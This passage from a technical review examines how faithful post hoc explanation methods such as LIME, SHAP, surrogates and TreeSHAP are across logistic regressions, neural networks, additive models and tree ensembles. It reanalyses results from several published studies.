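In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues also report lower faithfulness for networks. They compared a logistic regression with a network with three hidden layers (50, 100 and 200 units) on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of school students' performance. The network had a larger prediction gap on unimportant features (all those outside the top five), which Dai and colleagues read as worse faithfulness. Because this measure has no fixed scale, the result is weak evidence about the explanations.

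### A comparison inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found no drop in faithfulness for the more complex model on its main measure, although it tests something slightly different. The study used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable idea.

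Xie and Al-Moubayed took 32,768 of these features from one layer of GPT-2 and trained two probes, small classifiers that take the features as input, to separate positive from negative film reviews. The probes were a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, with 32 hidden units. They then used SHAP to score the features for each probe.

To test the SHAP scores, the researchers raised 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted the model toward "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the MLP. With 116 features, sampling error alone gives the first figure a 95% range of roughly 0.08 to 0.42, so the two correlations are statistically indistinguishable.

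Both figures compare SHAP's explanations of the probes with effects on GPT-2, which may use a feature quite differently, so neither measures faithfulness to the probe. SHAP's scores for the linear probe are exact, yet their correlation with the effects is only 0.256, so inaccurate scores cannot explain the low correlation.

Scores for individual sentences favoured the linear probe. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off in 100 sentences, the correlation averaged 0.414 for the linear probe and 0.345 for the MLP. Among features that were active in the sentence, it was 0.202 for the linear probe and 0.077 for the MLP. The MLP used only the 116 selected features while the linear probe used all 32,768, so the probes differ in more than complexity.

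### Gaps between groups of people

Balagopalan and colleagues found smaller AUROC gaps between groups for the regression than for the network in nine of their twelve comparisons. With LIME, the average gap was 0.1 points for the regression and 3.0 for the network on income, 0.0 and 6.6 on the bar exam, and 0.0 and 0.7 on re-offending. Intensive care was again the exception, with a gap of 3.0 for the regression and 1.7 for the network. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear surrogates match a logistic regression better than they match a network. Their results with tree surrogates fit this explanation, because the regression then had the smaller gap on only two of the four datasets.

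A surrogate that matches the model for everyone has no fidelity gap between groups, so the regression's tiny gaps are partly a result of its surrogates' high overall fidelity. When overall fidelity is lower, a less faithful surrogate can have a smaller gap. On the intensive-care data, the tree surrogate was less faithful to the network than to the regression (73.4% against 84.6%), but its gap between men and women was smaller for the network (3.0 points against 8.1).

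The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On the income data, the network's LIME gap was 3.0 points in AUROC but 20.6 points in accuracy, the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model give the same decision. LIME's surrogates mostly ranked people correctly, but they placed more members of one sex than the other on the wrong side of the threshold. The regression's accuracy gap was 2.4 points.

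The gap can also be small for a neural network. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar-exam network so that its rate of positive predictions differed less between races, the tree surrogate's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8.

Dai and colleagues conclude that group disparities are more likely when the explained model is complex and non-linear. They tested six explanation methods on three datasets, giving 18 combinations for each model. The methods were LIME, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and MAPLE, which fits local linear models using a tree ensemble. The groups' prediction gaps differed significantly in seven of the 18 combinations for the neural network and four for the logistic regression.

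This difference is small. If the type of model made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven against four would arise about 47% of the time (Fisher's exact test). This calculation assumes the 18 tests are independent, which they are not. Three of logistic regression's four disparities are on German Credit, where LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad all have a p-value of 0.032. Gradients and SmoothGrad always rank a logistic regression's features identically, so at least two of these three results are the same result counted twice.

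Each test also uses only ten values. Dai and colleagues split each dataset at random five times and compared the five averages for one group with the five for the other. Ten values can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of these put the five highest values together, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The possible p-values closest to the usual cut-off of 0.05 are 0.032 below it and 0.056 above it. Five results have a p-value of exactly 0.056, and counting them would change the totals to ten for the network and six for the regression. The splits also share many of the same people, so the averages are less independent than the test assumes.

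The German Credit results show a deeper problem with this measure. For every applicant, a logistic regression's gradient ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients, so Dai and colleagues' ground-truth test found no difference between men and women (p = 1.0). Yet the prediction gap for the same explanations differed significantly between the sexes. Both sexes have the same top five features, so the noise that the test adds moves their log-odds in the same way. The disparity therefore doesn't reflect a difference in faithfulness and can only come from the conversion to probabilities, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability more when it is near ½.

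Other measures do not strengthen the case that neural networks fare worse. Dai and colleagues also tested how much explanations change when the input changes slightly (stability), how much they change when the method runs again on the same input (consistency), and how many features get a score above 0.01 (sparsity). With the prediction gap included, there were 72 tests per model. By the paper's count, 15 were significant for the network and 13 for the regression. According to the text, four of the five stability disparities were for the network, but by the printed p-values only three were.

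### Simulations that vary the data

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of these gaps by simulating 20,000 people in two groups of about equal size, with two features, L and C, and a yes/no outcome. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, and explained both using LIME without its usual binning.

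Mhasawade and colleagues changed one aspect of the data at a time:

- They reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the training data to as little as 5%.
- They removed that group's training records with low values of L, so that the training data covered only part of the group's range. This is a covariate shift.
- They made L affect the outcome differently in the two groups, a concept shift. In the strongest version, L had a weight of 0.5 for one group and −1.5 for the other.
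- They left C out of the model and varied how strongly it affected the outcome.

The table shows the difference between the groups in how often LIME's surrogate and the model made the same decision, in percentage points.

| Simulated data | Features of the model | Regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group is 5% of training data | L, C | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Training data cover 20% of the group's range | L, C | 0.05 | 0.84 |
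| Training data cover 20% of the group's range | L, C and group | 2.2 | 4.46 |
| Strong concept shift | L, C | 0.04 | 27.63 |
| Strong concept shift | L, C and group | 0.55 | 5.92 |
| C has a strong effect | L, C and group | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| C has a strong effect | L and group | 0.06 | 1.55 |

A group's small share of the sample made almost no difference when the models did not use group membership. When they did, the reported gaps at a 5% share were 0.52 points for the network and 1.60 for the regression. These figures look swapped, because elsewhere in the paper the network is reported to have the largest gap in that experiment.

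The gap of 27.63 points stands out. With groups of equal size, it means the surrogates matched the network's decisions for at most 86% of people overall, even if they matched every decision for one group.

Under a strong concept shift, the effect of L depends on group membership. The regression has no interaction term, so it gives L the same weight for everyone. It misses the pattern but stays linear, so LIME can still describe it easily. The network can learn the pattern even without a feature for the group, because in these data L − 0.3C clusters around 0 for one group and 0.7 for the other. It can infer the group from L and C and then reverse the effect of L, which no linear surrogate in L and C can express. This is probably why leaving out the group made the network's gap so much larger. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that excluding the group may mask its importance in the predictions.

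These results support the mismatch view more than the complexity view. The same network architecture had a gap of 0.19 points when the true boundary was a straight line and 27.63 points when the data contained a strong interaction. The results also show a drawback of simple models that faithfulness scores don't measure, since the regression's explanations were faithful to a model that had failed to learn how the outcome depended on the inputs.

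The network's gap was also larger on the census income data, but how much larger depended on the experiment. When the training data had equal numbers of men and women and the features included sex, the gap was 7.8 points for the network and 6.3 for the regression. In the experiment that tested the effect of omitting nationality, the gaps were 8.3 and 1.7 points when nationality was included. When the training data covered only a fifth of the range of men's working hours, the two models were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.46.

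### Disagreement between methods

If two explanation methods rank the features differently for the same prediction, at least one of them seems to be wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often met such conflicts. The researchers then measured how much six methods agreed on which features matter most, in what order and with what sign.

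On both COMPAS and German Credit, the neural network showed "similar or stronger" disagreement between explanation methods compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, and that its features' contributions are harder to disentangle. The methods would then be more likely to produce explanations that are false in different ways.

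Disagreement between explanations is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because correct explanations can also disagree. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on these data, gradients and gradient times input disagreed strongly on every model, including the logistic regression. Both methods describe a logistic regression correctly, but gradients reflect its coefficients and gradient times input reflects each feature's contribution. Some of the disagreement on the neural network will also come from methods measuring different things rather than from errors.

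Methods can also agree without being right. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's MLP probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects on GPT-2. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control when they train a model, so methods may agree on a network because of its training objective.

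Comparing methods that rank a logistic regression's features identically would be more revealing, because any disagreement between them on a network must come from the network's non-linearity. Gradients and SmoothGrad are one such pair, and gradient times input and integrated gradients with a reference of zero are another. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within both pairs on the networks too. This suggests that these networks were close to linear around most inputs, and that much of the disagreement recorded in the study reflects differences in what the methods report.

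The kind of feature seems to matter more than the size of the model. The explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven, for both the regression and the network. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for an 18-layer network when the features were regions of the picture. For the same network, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

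### The results side by side

Balagopalan and colleagues' global surrogates give the most direct evidence on whether explanations of neural networks are less faithful, because AUROC does not depend on the scale of the outputs and the surrogates were tested on new data. The surrogates were more faithful to logistic regression than to the networks, by between almost nothing and 11 points. The other studies measure something less closely related to faithfulness or mainly report gaps between groups.

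| Study | Data and measure | Overall level | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Four datasets; AUROC of LIME, additive and tree surrogates | Higher for the regression in 10 of 12 comparisons | Smaller for the regression in 9 of 12 comparisons |
| Dai and colleagues | Three datasets, six methods; prediction gap | Apparently lower for the network, but scale may explain it | Significant in 4 of 18 tests for the regression and 7 of 18 for the network |
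| Mhasawade and colleagues | Simulated data; share of decisions that LIME matches | At most 86% for the network under strong concept shift | Up to about 2 points for the regression and 28 for the network |
| Krishna and colleagues | COMPAS and German Credit, six methods; agreement between methods | Agreement similar or lower for the network (indirect evidence) | Not measured |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Film reviews; correlation of SHAP with effects on GPT-2 | 0.256 for the linear probe, 0.279 for the MLP; lower for the MLP on single sentences | Not measured |
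| Eshbaugh | Insurance and housing; R² of a linear surrogate | 1 for any linear regression; 0.92 and about 0.65 for the networks | Not measured |

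## What tests on models with known workings show

Comparisons between regressions and networks are limited because nobody knows how much each feature truly contributes to a network's output. Ground-truth tests avoid this problem by using transparent models, whose feature contributions are known. If the model is a formula, researchers can also choose how many features, interactions and non-linear terms it has.

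The drawback is that transparent models are simpler than most networks, so a method that explains them well may still fail on a large network. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, therefore treat such tests as a sanity check. They argue that success on a simple model proves little, but that a method that fails on one is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex model. The largest study of this kind has results that go against the second claim.

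### Two thousand synthetic formulas

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) introduces a program that generates models with known contributions. Each model is a sum of effects, F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ, and each effect depends on one feature or on a few interacting features. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes the same experiments in more technical detail.

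The program produced 2,000 formulas, which varied in five ways:

- The data had between 2 and 1,024 features.
- The formula ignored up to 95% of them.
- It applied up to 1.5 non-linear operations per feature used, such as squares, logarithms and exponentials.
- It contained up to one interaction for every two features used.
- Each interaction involved two or three features, a number called its order.

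Carmichael and Scheirer explained the formulas with LIME, Kernel SHAP, MAPLE, SHAPR and partial dependence plots (PDP). SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features. PDP show the model's average output at each value of a feature.

An interaction has no separate single-feature contributions to compare with the scores, so the researchers use a matching algorithm. It links each effect in the formula to every score that shares a feature with it, then groups everything connected by these links. For F = x₁x₂ + x₃², it groups the scores for x₁ and x₂ with x₁x₂, and the score for x₃ with x₃². At the input (1, 1, 1), an explanation counts as perfect if the scores for x₁ and x₂ add up to 1 and the score for x₃ is 1.

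The methods report different quantities, so Carmichael and Scheirer first convert the scores. They multiply each coefficient from LIME and MAPLE by its feature's value, and they add the average contribution back to SHAP's scores. They then measure the cosine distance between the explained and true contributions, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. They also measure Euclidean distance, which reflects the size of the contributions as well as their direction.

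For all five methods, the error grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. SHAP had the lowest error. SHAPR handled interactions much worse than ordinary SHAP, which surprised the researchers.

The methods were not all tested on the same formulas, because each could explain only some of them. SHAP explained 91%, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME often failed because some of its altered copies had no valid output, such as when a formula took the logarithm of a negative number. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew because it had succeeded only on the simpler of the large formulas.

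The design also makes it hard to separate the causes. The program sets the numbers of interactions and non-linear operations in proportion to the number of features used, so a formula with more features usually has more of both. Each added interaction can also add non-linear operations. Interaction order is the easiest of the three factors to isolate, because the program sets it independently of size. Carmichael and Scheirer also analysed error by the number of non-linear operations, but they report no figures or conclusion from that analysis.

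### Why SHAP's error rose at all

If the software calculated SHAP scores exactly, they would pass this test perfectly on every formula, however many interactions it had. SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved, so the scores in a matched group add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and the researchers add the average back. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the scores of ½ and ½ have the correct total of 1, so they pass perfectly even though they don't show the interaction.

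SHAP's errors must therefore come from the approximation in Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to a sample of feature subsets. For an additive model, the regression fits perfectly whichever subsets are sampled. Interactions leave residuals, which cause errors in the scores, and with more features the sample covers a smaller share of the subsets. This probably explains much of the rise in SHAP's error.

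Another source of error appears in the study's formula x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, where SHAP's average cosine distance was 0.492. Its scores became less accurate as one of the features approached zero. The fraction x₄/x₁ grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero, so it has no stable average for SHAP to subtract.

The matching is equally lenient towards the other methods, because it does not test how an explanation divides a group's total among the features. The recorded errors therefore exclude the failure that the mismatch view predicts for interactions.

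### Additive models did worse than networks

Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on real data. Their additive model builds each single-feature effect from 25 splines, which are smooth pieces of curve, and each interaction from a grid of splines. Their neural network follows the design of neural additive models, with one small ReLU network for each effect, including interactions. On each dataset, both models received the same randomly chosen effects, so they had the same possible interactions. The table shows the average cosine distance.

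| Dataset | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | Additive | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| Boston housing | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO (HELOC) | Additive | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO (HELOC) | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
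| Handwritten digits | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

PDP, LIME and MAPLE all had larger errors on the additive model than on the network, on every dataset with both models. LIME's error of 0.949 on the FICO data means its scores were almost perpendicular to the true contributions. SHAP's error never exceeded 0.003 on these three datasets.

Carmichael and Scheirer write that a method that does badly on these transparent models should not be expected to do well on black boxes. Their table is a reason for caution about that inference, because LIME's error was 0.781 on the additive COMPAS model but only 0.062 on the network.

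The researchers do not explain why the additive models fared worse. The two models had the same structure, so the difference probably comes from the shapes of the fitted curves. A curve made from 25 splines can bend many times, and small ReLU networks may have learned straighter ones. The researchers ran LIME without its usual bins, so it fitted one slope per feature, which they multiplied by the feature's value. This gives the right contribution for a straight line through zero but not for a curve. For x² at x = 1, a very narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of 2 and a contribution of 2 × 1 = 2, but the true contribution is 1.

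A second possible cause, unrelated to faithfulness, is how a model's formula divides constants among its curves. An additive model can move a constant from one curve to another without changing any prediction. For example, if f₁ = x₁ + 5 and f₂ = x₂ − 5, the model is x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), LIME's slopes of 1 and 1 give contributions of 1 and 1, while the contributions in the formula are 6 and −4. The cosine distance is 0.80, although LIME has described the model perfectly. SHAP avoids this penalty because the researchers add each group's true average back to its scores. Carmichael and Scheirer found that some explained curves had roughly the right shape but were too high or too low throughout. If the splines contained larger constants than the networks did, this could account for part of the gap.

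Some errors were more serious than a shifted constant. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in a town, and the network used it to predict house prices. The researchers measured each method's error on this feature as the RMSE between the explained and true curves, divided by the interquartile range of the true contributions. SHAP's error was 0.129, SHAPR's 1.68, LIME's 3.04 and MAPLE's 3.59. MAPLE missed the effect entirely, and LIME captured only its average size. Someone using either of these two methods to audit the network for racial bias could have missed how race affected its predictions.

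The table is also relevant to surrogate error. A method's contributions add up to a prediction, which can be compared with the model's output even when the true contributions are unknown. Carmichael and Scheirer checked whether the methods with the most accurate totals were also the most faithful. The rank correlation was 1.0 for the COMPAS network but only 0.2 for the additive FICO model. These correlations are very rough because each comparison covered only four or five methods, but they show that a method can reproduce the output well and still assign it to the wrong features.

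### How far these networks resemble ordinary ones

Carmichael and Scheirer could calculate the networks' true contributions only because they built them to be additive in parts. In an ordinary fully connected network, all the features can interact, so the matching would put them in a single group, and any scores with the right total would count as perfect. The researchers acknowledge this and report how closely the groups match single features. On this measure, a feature with its own separate effect counts as 1, and an isolated pair of interacting features counts as ½.

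For LIME and SHAP, the average was 0.979 on Boston housing, 0.971 on COMPAS, 0.659 on FICO and 0.500 on the digits. The Boston and COMPAS models were therefore nearly additive. SHAP's only sizeable error, 0.049, was on the digit network, where every effect involved two pixels. That network also had 120 input features, so the result does not show whether the interactions or the number of features made SHAP's scores harder to calculate.

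The comparison of additive models with networks holds the interactions fixed and varies how each effect was fitted. It shows that whether a model is a neural network is a poor predictor of LIME's error. It can't show what happens when a network is free to learn many interactions, which is what most people mean by a complex network.

### Curves without interactions

Rahnama and colleagues tested curvature more cleanly. They explained a logistic regression and a naive Bayes classifier on each of 20 tabular datasets. For each feature, naive Bayes calculates how much more common an applicant's value is in one class than in the other. It combines these results as if the features were independent within each class, so its log-odds are a sum of single-feature terms. The version they used models each feature with a bell curve within each class, so each term is a parabola, or a straight line if the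 two bell curves are equally wide. The model can therefore be curved, but it has no interactions between features.

The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI). LPI replaces one feature's value with the values from other records and averages the change in the output. All three explained the log-odds. The table gives the average rank correlation between the contributions each method estimated and the true ones, ignoring their signs, for three ways of scaling the numeric features before training.

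| Method | Model | Standardised | Min-max | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.150 | 0.315 |
| LIME | Naive Bayes | 0.552 | 0.641 | 0.596 |
| SHAP | Logistic regression | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.618 |
| SHAP | Naive Bayes | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.401 |
| LPI | Logistic regression | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.303 |
| LPI | Naive Bayes | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the explanations of naive Bayes were more accurate than those of the regression. If curvature alone made explanations unfaithful, the regression's explanations should have been more accurate.

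The results for logistic regression depend heavily on scaling, although scaling hardly changed the models' accuracy. Rahnama and colleagues leave open why this happens and why it affects only one of the two models. Part of the reason is probably how they define a feature's true contribution. For logistic regression, it is the feature's weight times its value, which depends on where the scale puts zero. Standardising puts zero at the mean, so average debt contributes nothing. Min-max scaling puts zero at the lowest value in the data, so average debt may count as a large contribution even if the predictions are the same. Naive Bayes compares how common a value is in the two classes, and shifting or stretching the scale does not change that comparison. This explains the results for LIME and LPI better than those for SHAP, which did not change under min-max scaling but rose under robust scaling.

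LPI's lead over SHAP on standardised data also puzzled the researchers, because LPI is not designed to divide the prediction among features. But on an additive model, LPI equals the exact SHAP score with its sign reversed, and this study ignores signs. Both models have additive log-odds, so any difference between LPI and Kernel SHAP must come from the software's approximations or its background records. One possible cause is a step in the SHAP software that removes features with small effects. Carmichael and Scheirer switched it off because it would have removed far too many features, while Rahnama and colleagues report changing only which output the software explains.

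This cannot fully explain the discrepancy. On standardised numeric features, exact scores should match the regression's contributions almost perfectly, but on Banknote, which has four numeric features, the average correlation was 0.898 for SHAP and 0.778 for LPI.

*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), a larger study by the same researchers, used 40 datasets and added linear regression. LIME and SHAP passed the sanity check on linear regression but frequently failed it on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The log-odds of logistic regression are as linear as the output of linear regression, so the form of the model cannot explain why logistic regression did worse. The two models were also tested on different data, because they solve different tasks. Rahnama and colleagues found that categorical features, correlated features, preprocessing and the number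 of samples could each affect accuracy significantly, but the effects depended largely on the model and the method.

How faithful an explanation appears also depends on the error measure. Rahnama and colleagues give an example with true contributions of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42 and explained contributions of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The explanation ranks the three features in reverse order, so the rank correlation is −1, yet the cosine distance is only about 0.18. LIME's cosine distance on the FICO network was slightly larger. A bank that reports the top reasons for a rejection needs the right order, so a low cosine distance would not be enough.

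### LIME's neighbourhood

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) show in *S-LIME* that LIME's settings can produce large errors even on a logistic regression. LIME makes altered copies of the input without regard to the neighbourhood width. If the neighbourhood is much narrower than the typical distance between the copies and the input, nearly all the weight falls on the input itself, and the surrogate has almost nothing to learn from. On a random forest trained to classify wines, LIME scored every feature zero when the researchers reduced the neighbourhood width from 0.75 to 0.1.

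Gaudel and colleagues' alternative to LIME, s-LIME, draws perturbed copies of the input from a distribution that narrows with the neighbourhood, and weights them equally. For a smooth model, its scores approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on logistic regressions, measuring recall, the share of the truly important features that an explanation includes. LIME's recall was 0.88 on the Diabetes data and 0.52 on COMPAS, while s-LIME's was 1.00 on both. Both methods explained the same model in each comparison, so LIME's neighbourhood caused the whole loss of recall.

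They also explained a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The table shows the R² of the linear surrogates, using the width that gave each method its best average R² on each model.

| Model | LIME, Diabetes | s-LIME, Diabetes | LIME, COMPAS | s-LIME, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The network had a lower R² than the regression in all four comparisons, as the complexity view predicts. But switching to s-LIME raised the network's R² by 0.25 on Diabetes and 0.48 on COMPAS. With s-LIME, the network's R² on Diabetes was only 0.03 below the regression's.

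The larger gap on COMPAS may come from features left out of the explanations rather than from curvature. Gaudel and colleagues allowed six features in explanations of the COMPAS network and eleven in explanations of the regression. The network is smooth, so a linear surrogate that could use every feature would fit it almost perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood. The missing features are therefore a likely cause of much of the remaining loss.

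Gaudel and colleagues found one way in which a complex model is harder to explain. On measurements of how the brightness of stars changes over time, a single width worked best for every input to a logistic regression. For a deep network, the best widths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A default width that suits one input may therefore be two hundred times too wide for another, and using the default for every input will make explanations of the network less faithful.

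### When the truth lies in the data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, set linear tasks directly against non-linear ones, using 40,000 small greyscale images per task. Each image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block figure, or both, on a noisy background. In the linear task, the model must tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. There are three non-linear tasks:

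- The figures multiply the background's brightness and are not simply added to it.
- The figures appear at random positions and angles.
- Both figures appear in every image, each either bright or dark, and the class depends on whether they match.

The matching task is a picture version of the product x₁x₂ with values of ±1. Neither figure reveals anything about the class by itself.

Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a plain neural network and a convolutional network, and counted a model as having learned a task only if its accuracy was at least 80%. They tested sixteen explanation methods. Many often did no better than random scores or simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model. Explanations for the same task could also look very different across architectures.

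These results are less damning than they sound because the benchmark takes its ground truth from the data, not the model. It treats the pixels that make up the figures as the correct answer, whichever pixels the model uses. Clark and colleagues note that a model might be just as accurate using only some of these pixels, so they chose measures that mainly penalize explanations for giving importance to pixels outside the figures.

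The benchmark still penalises faithful explanations of some models. Suppose the brightness of a pixel inside a figure, x₁, is the signal plus noise, and a background pixel, x₂, contains only the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and leaves only the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction although it has no relation to the class by itself. The gradient gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and −1, which describe this linear model exactly, but the benchmark would count the score for x₂ as a mistake.

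*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses these images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to test methods in the presence of suppressor variables. A method that ignores suppressor variables may be better at showing a doctor where a lesion is, but it describes the model less faithfully if the model subtracts the background. Different architectures can also use the background differently, so differences between their explanations may reflect real differences between the models. XAI-TRIS therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations of non-linear models are less faithful, even though it varies the linearity of the task more cleanly than most studies.

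### Which property predicts error

Interaction between features is the best-supported candidate for a general predictor of error. In the synthetic formulas, error rose with interaction order for all five methods, even though the test is more lenient when it matches larger groups of features. Every method also had higher error on formulas with more features, but in that experiment those formulas usually had more interactions too.

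Predicting LIME's error requires knowing the shapes of the model's single-feature curves and the width of the neighbourhood, as well as the model's interactions. Whether the model is a neural network is much less informative. On COMPAS, LIME's error rose from 0.062 to 0.781 when the researchers replaced a network with an additive model that had the same permitted interactions. On logistic regressions, s-LIME removed the error by changing only the neighbourhood.

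## Trees, random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree can be easy to read but impossible to describe with a slope. For example, a tree with a single split might output 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. That rule is the whole model, but its gradient at x = 0.1 is 0, which wrongly suggests that x doesn't matter.

A linear surrogate gives a different answer for every neighbourhood. Suppose it fits inputs spread evenly over a window that reaches a distance h to either side of 0.1. If h is below 0.1, the window misses the split and the slope is 0. Otherwise the least-squares slope is

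3(h² − 0.01) / (4h³)

| Half-width h | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | Undefined, as the output is constant |
| 0.17 | 2.89 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

The last two lines fit almost equally well, but their slopes differ by a factor of ten. With a half-width of 1, the line predicts that lowering x by 0.15 lowers the output by 0.11, when the output actually falls from 1 to 0. SHAP does better because its score correctly gives the output's height above the average. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is ½, so every positive x gets a score of ½. But because the score is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, it doesn't show how close an applicant is to the split.

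Defenders of the complexity view can count a jump as extreme curvature, in which case their view predicts that the slopes fail. But complexity defined this way has little to do with size, because adding trees can make the jumps smaller. For example, averaging 100 one-split trees with thresholds evenly spaced between −1 and 1 gives a staircase with steps of 0.01 that stays within 0.005 of a line with slope ½. A linear surrogate with a half-width of 0.5 then has an R² above 0.99, but the gradient is still 0 almost everywhere and as useless as before.

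### Why SHAP can be exact for thousands of trees

SHAP software usually has to approximate because there are so many feature subsets. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, avoid this with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that the other features therefore drop out of that leaf's part of the calculation. In a tree of depth six, at most six features matter for each leaf, even if the data have hundreds.

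TreeSHAP also avoids listing the subsets of those six features. It goes down the tree once and records, for each subset size, what share of the subsets would reach each branch. It repeats this for each tree. The SHAP scores of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' SHAP scores, so adding up the trees' scores gives the scores for the whole ensemble.

Adding trees makes TreeSHAP slower but not less accurate. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, it takes time proportional to TLD², while calculating Shapley values directly for M features takes time proportional to TLM2ᴹ. For 500 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each and the 23 features of the HELOC data, the first expression is about 1.2 million and the second about 6 trillion. One of the models that Lundberg and colleagues explained, which predicts the risk of death, has 6,765 trees.

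The scores are exact for the sum of the trees' outputs, which for boosted classifiers is usually the log-odds. Lundberg and colleagues note that no simple adjustment makes the scores exact for a non-linear transformation of that sum, such as a probability.

### Two trees with the same predictions and different explanations

The meaning of "exact" also depends on how TreeSHAP treats absent features, which differs between its two versions. At a split on an absent feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that went that way. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from a background sample, regardless of the values of the features that are present.

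A model that rejects applicants only if they have both heavy debt and missed payments shows the difference. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both problems, 40% have neither, and 10% have each problem alone. One tree tests debt first and another tests missed payments first, but they make identical predictions. For an applicant with both problems, the scores for debt and missed payments are:

| Version of TreeSHAP | Tree that tests debt first | Tree that tests missed payments first |
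|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.45 |
| Interventional | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

In the first tree, 80% of the people in the heavy-debt branch also have missed payments, so knowing only about the debt raises the average output from 0.4 to 0.8. Knowing only about the missed payments raises it to just 0.5, because the software sends half the weight down the branch without debt. The second tree reverses these values. A bank using the path-dependent version would give a different main reason for the rejection depending on which tree it had trained.

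Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, construct a similar pair of trees, which also fit the data about equally well. The top-ranked feature differs between the two for a non-negligible part of the data. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's score changes sign between two trees with the same predictions. The interventional version avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's outputs. But its estimates need a large enough background sample, and Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 records.

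The fault appears in trees with only two splits, so model size can't be its cause. Averaging trees can even remove it. A forest of the two trees above gets path-dependent scores of 0.30 and 0.30, the same as the interventional scores.

Lundberg and colleagues prove a related result for the Saabas method, an older shortcut that follows only the applicant's own path and credits each change in the average output to the feature tested at that split. In a single tree, the method gives features near the root too little credit when the model needs several conditions to hold at once. With on/off features and infinitely many fully grown random trees, the Saabas scores equal the path-dependent SHAP scores. Real ensembles are finite, and training fits their splits to the data, so the errors may shrink without disappearing.

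### What an exact score leaves out

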